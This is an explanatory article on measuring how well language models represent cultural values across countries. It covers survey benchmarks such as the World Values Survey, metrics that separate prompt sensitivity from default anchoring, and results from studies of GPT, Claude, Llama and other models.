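# Cultural representativeness of language model outputs: sensitivity to prompts and fixed defaults

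## What it means for a model to represent different cultures

Large language models are computer systems that write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. People in most countries use them for information and advice, and some of their questions have no agreed answer, such as whether divorce is acceptable or how far a government should provide for its citizens. Research on cultural representativeness compares models' answers to such questions with those of people in different societies.

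Interviewers for the World Values Survey, an international study of values and beliefs, ask people how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). When a researcher puts this question to a model without naming a country or culture, the reply is the model's default answer. The researcher can then add a cultural cue, which is anything in the prompt that points to a culture, such as a named country, a language or a personal name. If the researcher asks for the view of an Egyptian and then that of a Dutch person, Egypt and the Netherlands are the target countries.

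*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports a test of this kind, run between November 2024 and April 2025 on ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The prompts indicated a culture through their language, a stated nationality or both. On abortion, Egyptian survey respondents averaged 2.06 and Dutch respondents 7.64, while the models averaged 4.73 when prompted for the Arab world and 6.59 when prompted for the Netherlands. The models' answers shifted in the right direction, but the gap between them was 1.86 points, a third of the 5.58-point gap between the two groups of respondents.

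Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the prompt changes, whether or not the change in answers is accurate. Default anchoring is the tendency of answers to stay near the model's default, or near the countries that the default resembles, when the prompt targets another country. It is unrelated to the anchoring effect in psychology, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. A model can have both properties, so each needs its own measure.

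A model's default answer is hard to define. When the prompts in *LLMs and Cultural Values* specified no perspective, the models switched between answering as a person and as a machine. GPT-4 rated leisure either "very important" or "not at all important", and the second rating came with the explanation that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. Many researchers therefore ask models for the view of "a human" or of an average adult, and treat that as the default. The wording they choose affects every comparison with that default.

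### The surveys that serve as yardsticks

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and runs in waves of about five years. Most studies of language models use the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022. The European Values Study shares many of its questions, and researchers merge the two into the Integrated Values Surveys. By July 2020 the combined data covered 117 countries or territories and more than 638,000 respondents, according to *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020). Studies of models usually use only part of this data. For instance, *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) used 18 questions about whether actions such as abortion are justifiable, and averaged the responses within each of 63 countries.

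The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten indicators from these surveys into a map with two axes. The first, from traditional to secular-rational values, reflects how much importance people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The second, from survival to self-expression values, contrasts concern for economic and physical security with concern for tolerance, participation and quality of life. Together, the axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries in their national averages on the ten indicators. This figure does not cover differences between people in the same country.

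To place a model on the map, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, standardized each item by subtracting the survey mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They reversed items where necessary so that higher values meant more secular or more self-expressive, and averaged the items on each axis. Countries' answers go through the same steps, so a model can be compared with a country by the distance between them. Interpreting the direction of movement is more contentious. In its announcement of the *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the association behind the World Values Survey describes the drift towards secular and self-expressive values as an "emancipatory moral progression". Researchers can measure distances on the map without accepting that judgment.

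Hofstede's Values Survey Module grew out of a survey of employees at a large international company. Its 24 questions, answered on five-point scales, yield scores on six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism and long-term versus short-term orientation. Average scores are public for over 100 countries and regions, but each includes a constant that the publishers do not report. Researchers can check whether a model's country scores have the same order and spacing as the survey's, but the missing constant prevents them from checking whether the scores are too high or too low.

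Participants in the Global Study of Everyday Norms judge how appropriate an ordinary act is in a particular setting, whereas the older instruments mostly cover general principles. This matters because people do not always apply their principles in the same way. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave value questionnaires and concrete dilemmas to more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted which values people prioritised in the dilemmas, and the order could reverse from one topic to another. A model that matches a country on the World Values Survey may therefore still give advice that few people there would find sensible.

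The surveys have other weaknesses as benchmarks. Translation can change an item's meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the English item on "having casual sex" became, in the Arabic version, sex outside a formal marital relationship. Some survey researchers also doubt that the World Values Survey measures the same thing everywhere. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who found its value scales comparable only among advanced post-industrial democracies. Wightman and colleagues add that models' training data probably included both the questions and the published results, so a good match may partly reflect memorization.

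### Country as a stand-in for culture

Nearly all of these studies treat a country as a proxy for a culture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* acknowledges that this is "a gross simplification". Languages and religions cross borders, and most countries contain several of each. Many experiments also need to pair one language with one country, which fits Japan much better than India.

How much is lost depends on how closely values follow national lines, which scholars dispute. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary far more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations are strong cultural units, and that values cluster more by nation than by demographic group or world religion.

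The most direct evidence on how well language models represent different cultures comes from Wightman and colleagues. They put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in English and without naming a country. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each model's answers matched those of each of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. The average match was 0.09 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria. The largest gap between groups defined by a single personal characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Reweighting the respondents to give every country the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics hardly reduced the differences between countries.

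Country is thus a meaningful but incomplete measure of culture, at least in Europe. Country of residence alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in how well a model's default answers matched those of individuals, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics raised the range to between 28 and 43 percent. For most of the models, country mattered much less when the comparison used only the 21 questions on basic personal values and left out those on political and social issues, so the choice of questions can affect how closely culture appears to follow country.

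A country's culture also changes over time. Daryani and colleagues compared survey data for 40 countries since about 1999 with the answers of GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed position but several years behind it, and they rarely reproduced cases where a society had reversed an earlier change. The newest complete wave of the World Values Survey ended in 2022, so part of any mismatch found today may come from the age of the survey data.

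Even an accurate national average reveals little about how people's views vary within a country. The Swedish file in IHSN's *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021) records a mean answer on abortion of 8.0 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.6. That is a wide spread for a country with a reputation for agreement on the subject. A model that answered 8 every time would match the Swedish average but fail to represent the Swedes who answered differently. In surveys from 2023, Pew Research Center also found patterns in disagreement about abortion, with women, people on the left and people without a religion more likely to support legal abortion in many places.

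Matching the full spread of answers is a stricter test, but a model can pass it and still be wrong about each group within the population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences correctly predicts that half the population prefers A but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

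### Three kinds of pluralism

How a model should handle such disagreement is a separate question from who disagrees. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, and later work has largely adopted its terms.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On abortion, such a model would lay out the main positions and the reasons for them. Someone has to decide which answers fall inside the window, and a window drawn too wide gives fringe views the same standing as common ones.

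Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to faithfully reflect a specified perspective. For example, a model asked for an Egyptian view of abortion should give an answer that Egyptians would recognise. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalization (tailoring answers to an individual user) as steerable pluralism. When the perspective is as broad as "Egyptian", the model may reduce a varied population to a stereotype.

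Distributional pluralism is a matter of proportions. The model should give each answer as often as a reference population does. In the notation of Wu and Bodhwani, the condition is

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer, g the reference group, and P_M and P_H the probabilities for the model and for people. This suits simulated surveys. It is an odd goal for a general assistant, since nobody has settled which population should serve as the reference, and a model that copies a population's proportions will voice its harmful opinions at their usual rate.

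A model can meet one of these aims and fail the others. A balanced essay on abortion covers the reasonable positions but doesn't show how common each one is in Egypt. A model that answers 2 whenever the prompt names Egypt reflects the average Egyptian view but leaves out the minority who disagree. Steerable pluralism requires the model's answer to be faithful to the requested perspective, not just to change with the prompt.

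Research on countries has concentrated on the steerable and distributional aims. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the literature up to October 2026 by aim and reference group. For countries or regions, they counted seven studies of steerable pluralism and ten of distributional pluralism, but found none that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a given country.

### Whether answers ought to vary

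Whether a model should change its answer for different people is a separate question. It could give everyone the same answer, adapt to what it knows of the user, present several views, or take on a perspective only when asked. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ask whether writing in a particular language implies anything about a user's values, but take no position. *LLMs and Cultural Values* is also neutral, noting that answers that vary with language may fit local opinion better but are less consistent.

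Researchers who study cultural bias sometimes underestimate the case for consistent answers across languages. A question in Arabic may come from a student in Berlin or a Christian in Cairo. If a model gives abortion a lower score because the question is in Arabic, it attributes to that person a view they never expressed. This error is most likely to affect people who disagree with the majority around them, and they may have turned to a model because of that disagreement. Consistent answers are also easier to predict and check.

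A model that gives everyone the same answer will reflect some societies' views more than others. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model made by the AI company Anthropic and found its default answers closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Giving every user these defaults treats users alike in form, but some get their own society's views while others get those of a foreign society. Sorensen and colleagues object on practical grounds that a model that cannot leave its default is of little use to people who do not share its values.

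Presenting several views avoids choosing for the user, and it may well be the best policy in a long conversation about abortion. But a model cannot do this when the task requires a single answer, such as recommending one book, ranking job applicants or deciding whether to remove a post.

Taking on a perspective only when someone asks for it respects the user's choice, but it can produce stereotypes. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent, while about 31 percent of Russians give that answer. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9 percent, which was even further from Russian opinion, and the model justified it with Orthodox morality and traditional family values. Across the whole set of questions, naming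 Russia did bring the model closer to Russian respondents, so a prompt can improve the overall match and still produce a caricature on a single issue.

Later models have produced cruder examples. In the tests for *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, replying as a Dutch person, described an ideal job organising bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama 3.1 opened several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". Such stereotypes may be easy to remove through training, but the underlying loss of variety seems harder to fix. Yao and colleagues found in 2026 that naming a culture brought simulated answers closer to those of its members, but the simulated answers still varied less than those of real people and leaned towards particular subgroups.

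The disagreement is smallest when a user asks directly how people in a certain country view an issue. A model can take the same position on abortion with every user and still report correctly that Egyptians, on average, rate it near 2. Such a request calls for accuracy, so an answer close to 5 is a mistake under any of the four policies.

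## How to measure sensitivity and anchoring separately

Suppose a model answers 5 when a prompt asks for an Egyptian view of abortion, which Egyptians on average rate near 2. The model may have started from a default of 7 and moved part of the way towards the Egyptian average, or it may answer 5 for every country named in a prompt. To tell which, a researcher needs the model's default answer, its answers for several target countries and those countries' survey results.

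In the formulas below, B is the model's default answer, R is its answer when the prompt contains a cultural cue, and H stands for the human answers in the target country. The distance between two answers, d, can be as simple as the number of points between them on a ten-point scale.

### Size and direction of the change

Wedgwood and colleagues measure the effect of a cue with two formulas:

shift magnitude = d(R, B)

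directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

Shift magnitude measures prompt sensitivity. Directional alignment is positive if the cue moves the model's answers closer to those of people in the target country and negative if it moves them further away.

Shift magnitude and directional alignment can differ widely. When Durmus and colleagues named Russia in their question about sex between unmarried adults, the shift magnitude was about 73 percentage points. But the model's distance from Russian opinion grew from about 30 points to about 43, so directional alignment was about −13.

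An answer cannot get closer to its target by more than the distance it moves, so directional alignment is never larger than shift magnitude. Dividing alignment by shift gives the net share of the movement that brought answers closer to the target. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer, the average shift was 0.26 and the average alignment was 0.07, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The net share was therefore little more than a quarter.

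Both numbers depend on which answer is used as the default. Wedgwood and colleagues measure every shift from the model's answer to the English question that names no country, so when a Hindi prompt names India, the shift combines the effect of Hindi with the effect of naming India. Separating the two effects requires a second default, the model's answer to a Hindi prompt that names no country.

On a map with two axes, such as Inglehart and Welzel's, an answer can also move sideways. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), which studies requests to rewrite text rather than culture, splits a model's error into miscalibration, which is moving too little or too far in the requested direction, and side effects, which are changes nobody requested. Suppose the default lies at (0, 0), the target country at (4, 0) and the answer with a cue at (2, 3). The model has moved half the required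 distance on the first axis and drifted 3 units on the second. Its distance from the target falls from 4 to 3.6, so directional alignment is positive even though most of the movement was in the wrong direction. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on eight models and eight countries, reports that a smaller distance and an accurate direction do not always go together.

### An illustration with four models

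The following numbers are invented. People in three countries give average answers of 2, 5 and 8 to the same question, and four models all have a default answer of 7. When a prompt names each country in turn, the models respond as follows:

- The fixed model answers 7, 7 and 7.
- The compressed model answers 6, 7 and 8, which is the right order with too little movement.
- The scrambled model answers 8, 2 and 5, which is as much variation as in the survey but in the wrong pattern.
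- The midpoint model answers 5, 5 and 5, moving to the middle of the human range whenever a prompt names any country.

The compressed model misses the three human averages by 4, 2 and 0 points, and the midpoint model misses them by 3, 0 and 3, so both have an average error of 2. Their average directional alignment is also the same because they share a default, but only the compressed model distinguishes between the countries. Shift magnitude does not show which model does this, since the midpoint model moves three times as far.

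Detecting cultural differentiation takes measures that compare several countries at once:

spread ratio = standard deviation of R across countries / standard deviation of H across countries

pattern correlation = correlation between R and H across countries, for one question

average offset = average of R − average of H

H is each country's average answer. A spread ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary between countries as much as people's do, and a ratio below 1 means they vary less. Pattern correlation is high when the model gets the countries' order and relative spacing right, even if it places them too close together or too high on the scale. The average offset is how far the model's answers are above or below people's overall.

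| Model | Average error | Shift magnitude | Directional alignment | Spread ratio | Pattern correlation | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (7, 7, 7) | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | +2 |
| Compressed (6, 7, 8) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | +2 |
| Scrambled (8, 2, 5) | 4 | 2.67 | −1.33 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Midpoint (5, 5, 5) | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Many studies square the errors before averaging them. The average squared error then splits exactly into three parts:

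average squared error = offset² + (s_R − s_H)² + 2(1 − r) · s_R · s_H

where s_R and s_H are the standard deviations of the model's and people's answers across countries (dividing by the number of countries), and r is the pattern correlation. The parts correspond to a wrong overall level, a wrong amount of variation and a wrong pattern. The compressed model's squared error is 4 + 2.67 + 0 = 6.67. The midpoint model's is 0 + 6 + 0 = 6, so on this measure the model that treats all countries alike comes out ahead. The scrambled model's error of 18 comes entirely from the pattern.

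A straight line summarises the same information:

R = a + b·H + error

A perfect model has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. The compressed model's line is R = 5.33 + 0.33·H, so a difference of 3 points between two countries shrinks to 1 point. The slope equals the spread ratio multiplied by the pattern correlation, so a slope well below 1 indicates compression only if the correlation is close to 1. For example, the scrambled model has a slope of −0.5 even though it doesn't compress differences.

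The offset shows where the answers are centered. The compressed model's answers average 7, which is its default, as expected from default anchoring. The midpoint model's answers average 5, so they have moved away from its default even though they no longer differ between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) tested ten models on 20 countries and reports a similar pattern, with the models' scores for all the countries close together and near the middle of nearly every dimension. The paper therefore proposes a ratio that combines a model's error for a country with how far its answer is from the global average.

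### Noise and missing values

Pattern correlation is undefined when a model gives every country the same answer, and studies handle this differently. *LLMs and Cultural Values* leaves such cases out of its averages, which removes some of the clearest cases of anchoring. Counting them as zero would usually lower the average. With only 11 countries, as in that study, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so averages over many questions are more informative than any one result.

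Random error can push the spread ratio either way. When a survey has few respondents per country, chance differences between samples make countries look more different than they are, which lowers the ratio. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) corrected for this by splitting each society's respondents in half and keeping only the variation that both halves shared.

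Random variation in the model's answers raises the spread ratio, so averaging fewer answers to each question can make the model look more responsive to culture. In one part of the same study, covering 26 societies, GPT-5.4 had a ratio of 0.53 when the researchers averaged five answers to each question, but about 0.64 when they averaged two.

### Comparing the target with other countries

The midpoint model's positive alignment in the illustration has nothing to do with the country named. Any cue would have produced it. Off-target comparisons detect this, and *LLMs and Cultural Values* uses two kinds. Let R_i be the answer to a prompt that names country i, and H_i the human answers there. In terms of distance, the comparisons are:

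between prompts = average of d(R_j, H_i) over all other countries j − d(R_i, H_i)

between countries = average of d(R_i, H_j) over all other countries j − d(R_i, H_i)

The comparison between prompts tests whether the model's answers are closer to Egyptians' answers when the prompt names Egypt than when it names other countries. The comparison between countries tests whether the model's answers for Egypt are closer to Egyptians' answers than to those of people elsewhere. In both comparisons, a positive result favours the target country, here Egypt.

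For the compressed model, the comparison between prompts gives 1.5, 0 and 1.5 for the three countries, and the comparison between countries gives −2.5, 1 and 4.5. Naming the country where people average 2 brings the model's answer closer to people there than naming the others does, but that answer, 6, is still much closer to people in the other two countries. The model is therefore both sensitive to the cue and anchored. For the fixed and midpoint models, the comparison between prompts gives 0 for every country.

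Both comparisons average 1 for the compressed model. Their averages over all countries are always equal because they use the same pairs of answers, so only the figures for individual countries can show the difference. *LLMs and Cultural Values* applies the comparisons to correlations instead of distances. As with the compressed model, the answers to its English prompts naming India fitted Indian respondents better than answers to prompts naming other countries did, but they fitted people in other countries even better.

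The choice of comparison countries affects how hard the test is. Human answers in Germany and the Netherlands are very similar, so when the target is Germany, a model can easily pass a comparison with Egypt without being able to tell Germans from the Dutch.

### Single answers and spreads of opinion

Surveys record how answers vary among people, while many studies collect only one answer from the model. A single answer can never fully match a spread of human answers. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 and half answer 10. Any answer from 1 to 10 is then 4.5 points away from people's answers on average, so a model that answers 1 scores the same as one that answers 5 or 10.

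The same problem arises when the options have no order. For these questions, Wedgwood and colleagues use total variation distance, which for a single answer equals the share of people who chose a different option. If 62 percent of people chose the most common option, the lowest distance a single answer can get is 0.38 rather than 0.

The best possible distance is larger in divided countries than in countries where most people agree, so a larger gap does not necessarily mean the model represents a country less accurately. Disagreement among the people surveyed also limits directional alignment, which partly explains GPT-5.4's low share of useful movement.

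Researchers can compare the model's answer with the country's average, but this ignores disagreement among respondents. They can also ask the model the same question many times and compare the distribution of its answers with the distribution of people's answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested two ways of getting answers from four small open models (LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B). One always took the most likely next word, which gives a single fixed answer, and the other drew repeated random samples. When Mistral explained its reasoning before answering, its average squared difference from American respondents was 0.188 with the fixed answer and 0.022 with samples.

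On the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. Depending on the procedure, the same model looked either about as close to Americans as people in another Western country are, or further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question.

The choice of distance can also change the result, so a finding that holds under only one distance deserves little confidence. For LLaMA 3, sampling reduced the average squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 when the model replied with a number only, but it increased the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole distributions and ignores the order of the options, so under this measure an answer of 9 is no closer to 10 than an answer of 1 is.

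### Correlations across questions

Some studies correlate a model's answers with a country's answers across many questions, instead of comparing countries on one question. These correlations can be high just because people everywhere give higher answers to some questions than to others. Suppose the averages across countries on three questions are 2, 5 and 9, and people in one country answer 3, 5 and 8. A model that answers 2, 5 and 9 for every country has a correlation above 0.99 with that country, although its answers contain no information about how the country differs from the rest.

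Subtracting each question's average across countries corrects this. The country's answers become +1, 0 and −1, and the model's become 0, 0 and 0. Researchers can then correlate these deviations, or fit a line to them to see how much of each country's difference from the average the model reproduces. The subtraction also removes any average offset, so they need to report that separately.

Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios. The models were much better at telling acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour than at predicting how societies differ. Within a society, the predictions correlated with the survey ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average, depending on the model. For a single scenario across societies, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33.

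Off-target comparisons also help somewhat here. A pattern that all societies share raises the correlation with both the target country and other countries, so comparing the two correlations removes much of its effect.

### Ruling out other explanations

Even a well-chosen measure does not show what caused a change in the answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that survey tests rely on assumptions that researchers often don't check. One is stability, the assumption that the result is a property of the model and not of the test's design. They also question whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

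Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on stability with a noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

All three terms are standard deviations. For each question, σ_seed measures variation across ten runs of an identical prompt, σ_prompt measures variation across 30 wordings of it, and σ_culture measures variation across the average answers of different models. In tests of 12 models between May and July 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models, the ratio exceeded 1 for 42 percent of the valid combinations of model and question.

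That figure concerns default answers, and it is a reason not to judge from one prompt which country a model's default resembles. It does not measure whether models respond to a named country. To measure that, the denominator should be the variation in one model's answers when the prompt names different countries. The 30 wordings also included friendly and combative tones, so part of what Nguyen and Ahmad count as noise may be a reasonable response to a different kind of request.

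A placebo cue adds an irrelevant detail to the prompt, such as a house number, whereas rewording keeps the request the same. If the irrelevant detail shifts the answers as much as a country's name does, the size of the shift is not evidence of sensitivity to culture. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) used this control when GPT-4o and a Claude model rated texts. Some irrelevant details changed the ratings more than personal characteristics did, but the changes from personal characteristics were more systematic. Researchers should therefore compare the direction of the shifts from placebo and cultural cues, as well as their size.

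Prompts in different languages need a further control, because a model may respond to the language without distinguishing the countries where people speak it. Comparing answers for countries that share a language can reveal this. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models including LLaMA-3.1-8B and ALLaM-7B. With Arabic prompts, 66.5 percent of questions received identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries, compared with 46.5 percent with English prompts. Identical answers are an error only where the populations differ, so this control also needs survey data from each country. Eriksson and colleagues had an especially suitable pair in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, because respondents in both countries completed the same Arabic questionnaire.

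The table matches each possible confusion to the control that removes it.

| Possible confusion | Control | Result that would support sensitivity to the target country |
|---|---|---|
| Any country's name improves the fit, for example by moving answers to the midpoint | Off-target countries | Naming the target improves the fit to its people more than naming other countries does |
| Any added detail changes the answer | Placebo cues | The country's name moves answers towards the target more than irrelevant details do |
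| The effect depends on one particular phrasing | Rewording | Differences between countries keep their direction and approximate size across wordings |
| Answers vary by chance from run to run | Repeated sampling | Differences between countries are larger than differences between identical runs |
| The model responds to a language and not to a country | Two countries that share a language | Answers for the two countries differ in the same way as their survey results |

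## Surveys given to models with and without a named country

The simplest test of prompt sensitivity is to give a model the same survey twice, first without a country in the prompt and then with one. This test needs no translation and few prompts, and researchers have used it on models from GPT-3 to GPT-5.5.

### An early test on global opinions

Durmus and colleagues put 2,556 multiple-choice questions to one Anthropic model in 2023. Most came from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and 353 from the World Values Survey. In the default condition, they used the original English wording. In the second, they asked the model how someone from one of six named countries would answer. In the third, they asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country. The model produced the translations itself, and native speakers who rated a sample gave them average marks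 between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5.

For each question, the study compared the probability the model gave to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. When the prompt named a country such as China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to those of respondents in that country. Translating the questions did not have this effect. When asked in Russian, for example, the model still gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries.

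One question was whether a government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, the model answered yes, as did 57 percent of Turkish respondents. When asked in Turkish, it answered that people should be free to make such statements, citing freedom of expression as a basic right.

Naming a country improved the overall fit with survey responses but left errors on individual questions, such as the exaggerated Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage. The model mostly agreed by default that people are better off in a free market, but mostly disagreed when the prompt named Turkey. The explanation it generated gave surveys of Turkish citizens as the basis for this answer, although most Turkish respondents had agreed. When asked how a Russian would rate equal rights for women, the model chose "not too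 important" and described Russia as conservative and male-dominated. Durmus and colleagues warn that such answers may come from superficial associations between countries and values, so a shift toward a country's survey responses is weak evidence that a model understands that society.

A default can also resemble one country more than others without being close to it. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

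### Five GPT models on the cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind. Its final version covers GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024.

Tao and colleagues first rebuilt the Inglehart–Welzel map from survey data for 107 countries and territories, using ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, views on homosexuality, views on abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities people want children to learn. Principal component analysis reduces each respondent's ten answers to two scores, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. The two scores capture only 39 percent of the variation between individuals, so many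 differences between people do not appear on the map.

The researchers then asked each model the same questions. One prompt told the model to answer as "an average human being", and nine other versions used phrases such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". They set the models to give their most likely answer, converted the answers to a position on the map with the formulas used for people, and averaged the positions over the ten wordings. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try the others. Cultural distance is the straight-line distance from the model's position to a country's. Finally, they repeated the procedure for each country, describing the respondent as someone born and living there.

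When no country was named, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional.

Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. The fit improved for 71 percent of countries with GPT-4o, 78 percent with GPT-4 and 81 percent with GPT-4-turbo. These percentages don't measure how much the fit improved. GPT-3's fit improved for 80 percent of countries, more than GPT-4o's did, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

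### Countries that fitted worse once named

For the remaining 19 to 29 percent of countries, naming the country either did not help or made the results worse. The table lists the five countries where GPT-4o's results worsened most, and Jordan for contrast.

| Country or territory | Distance without a named country | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
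| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |

Some losses of this kind are unavoidable. GPT-4o's default answers were only 0.20 units from Finland, so naming Finland could improve the fit by at most 0.20 but could worsen it by much more. But with Finland named, the answers were 2.43 units away, which means they moved at least 2.23 units. Default anchoring cannot explain this loss, because a model that stayed at its default would have matched Finland almost exactly.

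A possible cause is that the method compares one imagined person with a national average. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people give the secular answer to each of several questions. A model that always picks the most common answer then describes someone who is secular on every question, and therefore more secular than the country's average. An imagined Finn whose answers were exaggerated in this way would lie well away from Finland on the map. Taiwan's result needs a different or additional explanation, because GPT-4o's default was already far from Taiwan.

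### Newer models

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models. They used the same ten questions and added a sentence telling the model that it was a citizen of the target country. The models' default answers again clustered in a small area on the self-expression side of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) also found a lean toward self-expression in all ten models they could place on the map.

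The most recent evidence comes from Daryani and colleagues, who tested four models on 40 countries. They asked the models what share of "a population of adults" would choose each answer, and then asked the same about the adults of a named country, rather than asking the models to play a person. Their map has a different scale, on which the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre, so only the percentages in the table below can be compared with the other two studies, and only roughly.

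| Study | Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% |
| | GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% |
| | GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% |
| | GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% |
| Eren and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 56% |
| | Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 29% |
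| | Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 35% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 39% |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 44% |
| Daryani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 64% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 65% |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 71% |
| | Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 61% |

Naming a country reduced the average distance for all 14 models, most of all for the four newest. The larger reductions may reflect a change in method as well as better models. Daryani and colleagues asked for the shares of a population, which avoids the problem of the exaggerated Finn, and they also used fewer countries and calculated the axes differently. Even under the same method, newer models do not always respond better. For example, the distance fell about half as much for Llama 4 as for the older Llama 3.3.

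When the prompt named a country, the answers of the four newest models also moved mostly toward that country's surveyed position. They shifted by 0.39 to 0.55 units on average, and their average distance from the surveyed positions fell by 0.32 to 0.38 units, a reduction equal to 70 to 83 percent of the shift, depending on the model.

In these tests, "Western" describes the defaults only loosely. In all four models, Argentina and Uruguay were among the five countries whose names changed the answers least. The United States was among the five for every model except Claude Opus 4.8. Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia were in the sample but were not among the five for any model. The wording may matter, because a question about a population of adults could lead a model to estimate answers for the whole world, whereas "an average human being" calls for one person's view. The sample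 included no Nordic countries, so the tests could not reproduce GPT-4o's closeness to Finland.

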